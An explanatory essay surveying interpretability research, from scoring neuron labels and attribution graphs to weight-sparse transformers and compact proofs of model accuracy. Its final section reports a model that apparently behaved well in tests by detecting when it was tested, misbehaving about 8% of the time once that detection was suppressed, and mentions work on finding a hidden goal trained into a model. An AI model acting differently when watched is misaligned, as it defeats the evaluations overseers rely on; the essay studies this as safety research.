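*Language models can explain neurons in language models* (Bills, Cammarata and colleagues, 2023) introduced the practice of scoring a label by its predictions. As Atkinson and Feucht (2024) explain in *Automated Interpretability*, one language model sees some text and a neuron's activity on each piece of it, and writes a short explanation of what the neuron responds to. Another language model then uses the explanation to simulate that one neuron, rather than a whole model, by guessing its activity. The score depends on how well the guesses match the neuron's actual activity.

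Bills and colleagues at OpenAI published GPT-4's explanations for all 307,200 neurons in GPT-2, an older model. The vast majority of the explanations scored poorly. Just over 1,000, or about 1 in 300, scored at least 0.8, and most of the neurons they described were not very interesting.

A description can score well despite serious mistakes. EleutherAI, a research group, gives the example of a feature that is active on the word "stop" only after "don't" or "won't". Suppose that "stop" appears ten times in a text of 1,000 words, and five of these follow "don't" or "won't". The label "the word *stop*" is then wrong in five of the ten places where it predicts activity. If the feature is either on or off, the predictions still have a correlation of about 0.7 with its real activity. EleutherAI says this kind of scoring favours labels that are too broad.

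A label may also predict when a neuron is active without showing what the neuron does. OpenAI points out that a neuron that responds to full stops might make the next word start with a capital letter, or might help count sentences. Someone who knew only what the neuron responds to couldn't predict the effect of switching it off.

*Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (2023) tested GPT-4's explanations of neurons in two ways. One test checked whether a neuron was active on all the text that referred to the stated concept and on no other text. The other checked whether the neuron played a causal role in how the model handled the concept. Even GPT-4's most confident explanations had high error rates, and the neurons they described played little or no causal role.

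People mislabel features too. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a language model made by Anthropic, adds two numbers. From examples of text, they thought one feature represented sums that end in 5, because a 5 tended to come next. The feature actually responded to adding a number that ends in 6 to one that ends in 9. Of the 10,000 ways to add two numbers from 0 to 99, the wrong label covers 1,000 and the right one covers 200. Ameisen and colleagues could discover the mistake by looking at the feature's activity on all 10,000. Nobody can list every request that a language model might refuse, so a mistake about a feature connected with refusals would be much harder to find.

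### Diagrams of one answer

Ameisen and colleagues made these labels as part of a method for diagramming how a language model produces one word of an answer. They trained replacement features, up to 30 million for Claude 3.5 Haiku, to imitate the layers that process each word separately. For a given prompt, they calculated how much each active feature contributed to other features and to the output, then removed the weakest contributions. They call the result an attribution graph.

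In a test that left out the easiest predictions, the replacement for a smaller, 18-layer model chose the same next word as the original in 50% of cases. To diagram how a model handles a particular prompt, Ameisen and colleagues therefore add corrections for whatever the features fail to reproduce. They also copy the original model's attention pattern, which determines how much information each position in the text takes from the others. These additions guarantee that the replacement gives the original's output for that prompt, so the match is not evidence that the two use the same procedure.

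A reader also has to choose between a complete graph and a manageable one. A graph's completeness score measures how far features, rather than unexplained corrections, account for its important inputs. For a prompt about an acronym, a graph with 236 nodes scored 0.87, and cutting it to 27 nodes lowered the score to 0.58. Even after pruning, many graphs have hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of connections, so researchers group similar features by hand and draw a simpler diagram.

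*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) includes a diagram of how a model completes the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is". Features for Dallas activate features for Texas, which combine with features for capitals to produce "Austin". The diagram also shows a more direct route from Dallas to Austin. To test the diagram, the researchers suppressed the Texas features in the real model and activated features for California, which they had found using a similar prompt about Oakland. The model then answered "Sacramento".

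Someone who had seen only the diagram could have predicted that answer, so the diagram supports counterfactual simulation, at least for changes inside the network. But similar predictions can be slightly wrong. For 36 + 59, Ameisen and colleagues found one route that computed the last digit and others that estimated the total. When they suppressed the features for the 6, the answer changed from 95 to 98, as if the model had added 9 to 9 to get the last digit. By the same reasoning, suppressing the features for the 9 should have given 92, but the model answered 91.

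Across many pairs of features, the influence shown in the graphs had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the effect of removing a feature from the real model. Predictions were reasonably good one layer after a change, but errors built up over later layers. The tests of individual diagrams were rather easy to pass, because the researchers usually changed several features at once and chose the layer where the change had the largest effect.

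Lindsey and colleagues estimate that the graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and the published examples come from these successes. One failure involved a multiple-choice question about the year the Second World War ended. The graph showed that the model answered "B" because a feature marked B as the correct option. It did not show how the model identified 1945 as correct, because that step depended on the attention pattern, which the method copies without explaining.

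An attribution graph describes a single case, like one path through a decision tree. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku completed with the word "during", and no feature was active on all twelve. Someone who understood one graph perfectly might therefore find different features in the next, and couldn't safely use the first to predict the model's answer to a new prompt.

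### Networks with fewer connections

In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI tried to make the network itself easier to describe. They trained small language models on Python code while forcing most of the weights to be zero. In the sparsest models, only about 1 weight in 1,000 was nonzero. For each of 20 simple tasks, they then looked for the smallest circuit that could still do the task well when the activity of every other part was fixed at its average. These circuits were about one-sixteenth the size of those in ordinary models that predicted code equally well.

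In one task, the model has to close a piece of quoted text with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. The circuit has 12 nodes and 9 connections:

1. One neuron responds to an opening quotation mark of either kind.
2. Another gives a positive value for a double mark and a negative value for a single one.
3. When the text ends, an attention step uses the first neuron to locate the opening mark and copies the second neuron's value, which determines the closing mark.

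Gao and colleagues checked that their circuits were both sufficient and necessary for the tasks. The models could still do a task when everything outside its circuit was disrupted, but did it badly when only the circuit was disrupted.

A more revealing example is how the model closes lists in Python, which begin and end with square brackets. A list inside another list needs two closing brackets, so the model has to track how many lists are open. Its circuit averages a signal for opening brackets over all the preceding text, and predicts two closing brackets if the average is high enough. With 10 symbols so far, one opening bracket gives an average of 0.1 and two give 0.2, so a threshold of 0.15 would separate them. But two opening brackets among 40 symbols average only 0.05, so the model should mistake the nested list for a simple one.

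Gao and colleagues found that the model did make this mistake when lists were long. They also correctly predicted that extra opening brackets in a comment before a simple list would make the model close the list twice. The problem with long lists occurred in the complete model as well as the isolated circuit, and even in ordinary models of similar ability. These predictions go well beyond labelling. Anyone who understands that the circuit takes an average can see that long lists will cause errors, so the description meets de Regt's main criterion of intelligibility.

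Gao and colleagues chose the three circuits they studied closely because they looked simple, and each took about a day of a researcher's work. The researchers also made the predictions themselves, as the Anthropic researchers did with their diagrams, so the results don't show whether anyone else could use the descriptions to make predictions. Researchers could test this by showing other people the bracket circuit and measuring the explanatory effect with questions about long lists and stray brackets.

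*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) applied the approach to single weights and found that a substantial fraction of the non-zero weights in these models could be explained individually, far more than in ordinary models. This makes the models more decomposable in Lipton's sense. But one weight can contribute to many circuits and do something different in each, so a list of explained weights doesn't yet explain the model's behaviour.

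### Shorter proofs need more understanding

All these tests use only a selection of inputs. Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, wanted a description good enough to prove something about every possible input. They trained 151 small transformers, the kind of network used in language models, to find the largest of four whole numbers from 0 to 63. Each had one attention layer and started from different random weights. The models' average accuracy was 99.92%.

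Each of these models has 64⁴ = 16,777,216 possible inputs, so a computer can prove how accurate a model is by trying them all. The proof requires no understanding, just as Tabitha could check the lender's decisions against her memorised table without noticing the pairs. The proof also gets 64 times longer with each extra number in the input.

A shorter proof has to use knowledge of how the model works. Gross and colleagues examined the weights and found that the models give more attention to larger numbers and copy the number that gets the most attention. Each increase of 1 multiplies the attention by about 3.4, so 42 gets about 12 times as much as 40. The copying is unreliable for numbers below about 7, but all four numbers are that small in only about 1 input in 7,000.

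Their proofs combine a calculation on a model's weights with a mathematical argument that the result, called a lower bound, can never exceed the model's true accuracy. A good proof is short, meaning that the calculation takes few operations, and its bound is tight, meaning close to the true accuracy. These aims conflict. For example, proving that a model is right at least 0% of the time takes no calculation, but that bound is usually far below the true accuracy.

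One of their proofs checks only inputs that contain at most three different numbers: the largest, the last and one other. Suppose the input is 42, 10, 25, 7. The model's output depends on a weighted average of what it copies from each position. If neither 10 nor 25 can cause a wrong answer as the only other number, a mixture of the two can't either. The proof can therefore cover this input by checking simpler ones such as 42, 10, 10, 7 and 42, 25, 25, 7. This makes the bound looser, because if the model gets any of the simpler inputs wrong, the proof counts the original as wrong too, even though the model may get it right.

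Still shorter proofs assume the worst about the smaller numbers as a group instead of checking each one. But the worst cases may be unable to occur together. Suppose a score is the sum of two parts that both depend on the same number. For one value of that number the parts are 5 and 1, and for another they are 1 and 5. The sum is always 6, but adding the lowest value of each part gives only 2. If the second part depends mainly on the shared number, we can add its average for each value of that number to the first part before looking for the minimum, which here gives the correct answer of 6. Gross and colleagues used this correction in many of their 102 kinds of proof.

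| Proof | Guaranteed accuracy, on average | Approximate number of operations | Unexplained dimensions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Try every input | 99.92% | 141 trillion | 1.1 billion |
| Check inputs with at most three different numbers | 95.3% | 34 million | 16,000 |
| Treat smaller numbers as a group, with the correction | 70.2% | 2 million | 8,000 |
| The same without the correction | 34.9% | 2 million | 8,000 |

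The last column shows how many quantities someone would still have to find by observation if the proof's assumptions about the model were true. A proof that tries every input assumes nothing about the model, so it leaves one quantity for each of the 64 possible answers to each of the 16.8 million inputs. Proofs that used more knowledge of the mechanism tended to be shorter and to leave fewer of these unexplained dimensions.

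The tightness of a bound also reflects how faithful the description is, and a vague label can't support a tight bound even if it sounds convincing. Some of the proofs assume that attention depends only on the size of each number, which is nearly true. Among proofs of the same kind, the bound tended to be tighter for models in which this assumption was closer to the truth.

### Errors that nobody can explain

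The main obstacle is the small part of a model's behaviour that a description leaves out. If researchers don't know how the resulting errors interact, they have to assume in a proof that the errors combine in the worst possible way. For example, if four numbers are each up to 10% too large, their product could be up to 46% too large. If some are too large and others too small, the product may be almost exactly right, but researchers can't assume this in a proof without justifying it. When Gross and colleagues approximated several parts of the attention calculation separately, the worst-case error was orders of magnitude larger than the real one, and the resulting bound was useless.

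They suspect that there is often no short explanation of why such errors don't build up. If so, even someone who has found the right idea behind a network may have to check some of its behaviour by brute force. One possible response is to replace worst-case guarantees with estimates of typical behaviour, though an estimate would not rule out a rare disaster.

*Evaluating Explanations* (2025) recommends using compact proofs to grade the accuracy and simplicity of explanations found by other methods. It cites further work on such proofs by Wu and colleagues (2024) and Jaburi and colleagues (2025). Each proof can use the particular features of one trained model, whereas the results on worst-case complexity apply to whole classes of models.

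But proof length is an imperfect measure of what a person understands. A computer carries out the 2 million operations, and a reader who understands that the model copies the largest number may not be able to follow the argument for the bound. The proof also needs an exact statement of what the model should do. Such a statement is easy to write for "find the largest number", but the people who checked robot specifications were often wrong about whether an exact statement captured the goal. Gross and colleagues acknowledge that their proofs gave them no qualitatively new insight into the models.

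### Full understanding or enough for the task

In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao and colleagues estimate that weight-sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power as ordinary models of similar ability. They don't expect their method to fully explain the most capable models. They hope instead to build a series of more understandable models up to the level of GPT-3, and to look for the same kinds of circuit in other models. The post announcing the paper calls the work "a very ambitious bet". The researchers admit that more capable models may do complex tasks in ways that have no simple description.

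In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda (2025) describes how his team at Google DeepMind gave up trying to reverse-engineer whole networks. Robert Wiblin, who interviewed him for a podcast, reports that Nanda considers the most ambitious version of the field "probably dead". The team's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* argues that researchers should choose a concrete task and judge their methods by how much they help with it.

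The team's main example is Claude Sonnet 4.5, which showed no misaligned behaviour in Anthropic's usual tests, apparently because it had become better at detecting when it was being tested. Anthropic's researchers compared the model's internal activity on two contrasting prompts to find a direction associated with being tested. When they subtracted this direction from its activity, the model behaved badly about 8% of the time. They knew very little about how the model detected tests, and more elaborate methods based on learned features did no better. DeepMind's team was also disappointed by such features. It expected classifiers built on them to work better on unfamiliar data, and they mostly didn't, although the features did help researchers discover things they hadn't thought to look for.

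The researchers needed only one way to change the model's behaviour, so a partial description was enough. Someone who wants assurance that a model has no dangerous tendencies needs a description that would include any it had. Lindsey and colleagues say that if their method found no problem in a model, that would be only weak evidence of safety, because the method could easily have missed one.

Changing a model's behaviour without understanding it also leaves doubt about why the change worked. Subtracting a direction might make a model behave badly because it no longer detects that it is being tested, or because the subtraction has disrupted something else. DeepMind's team describes distinguishing between these causes as a core difficulty. *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, written by one of the researchers behind the weight-sparse models, argues that knowing the mechanism makes it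 much easier to work out what is going on.

The two sides disagree less about how to test a claim of understanding. DeepMind's team praises an experiment in which researchers tried to discover a hidden goal that others had trained into a model. It also accepts predictions as a test, including predictions of which small change to a prompt will alter a model's behaviour and which specially built inputs will fool it. Gao and colleagues' description of their model passed a test of this kind, in which they put misleading brackets in a code comment. But DeepMind's team doubts that anyone will make models like Gao's efficient enough to use at the frontier.
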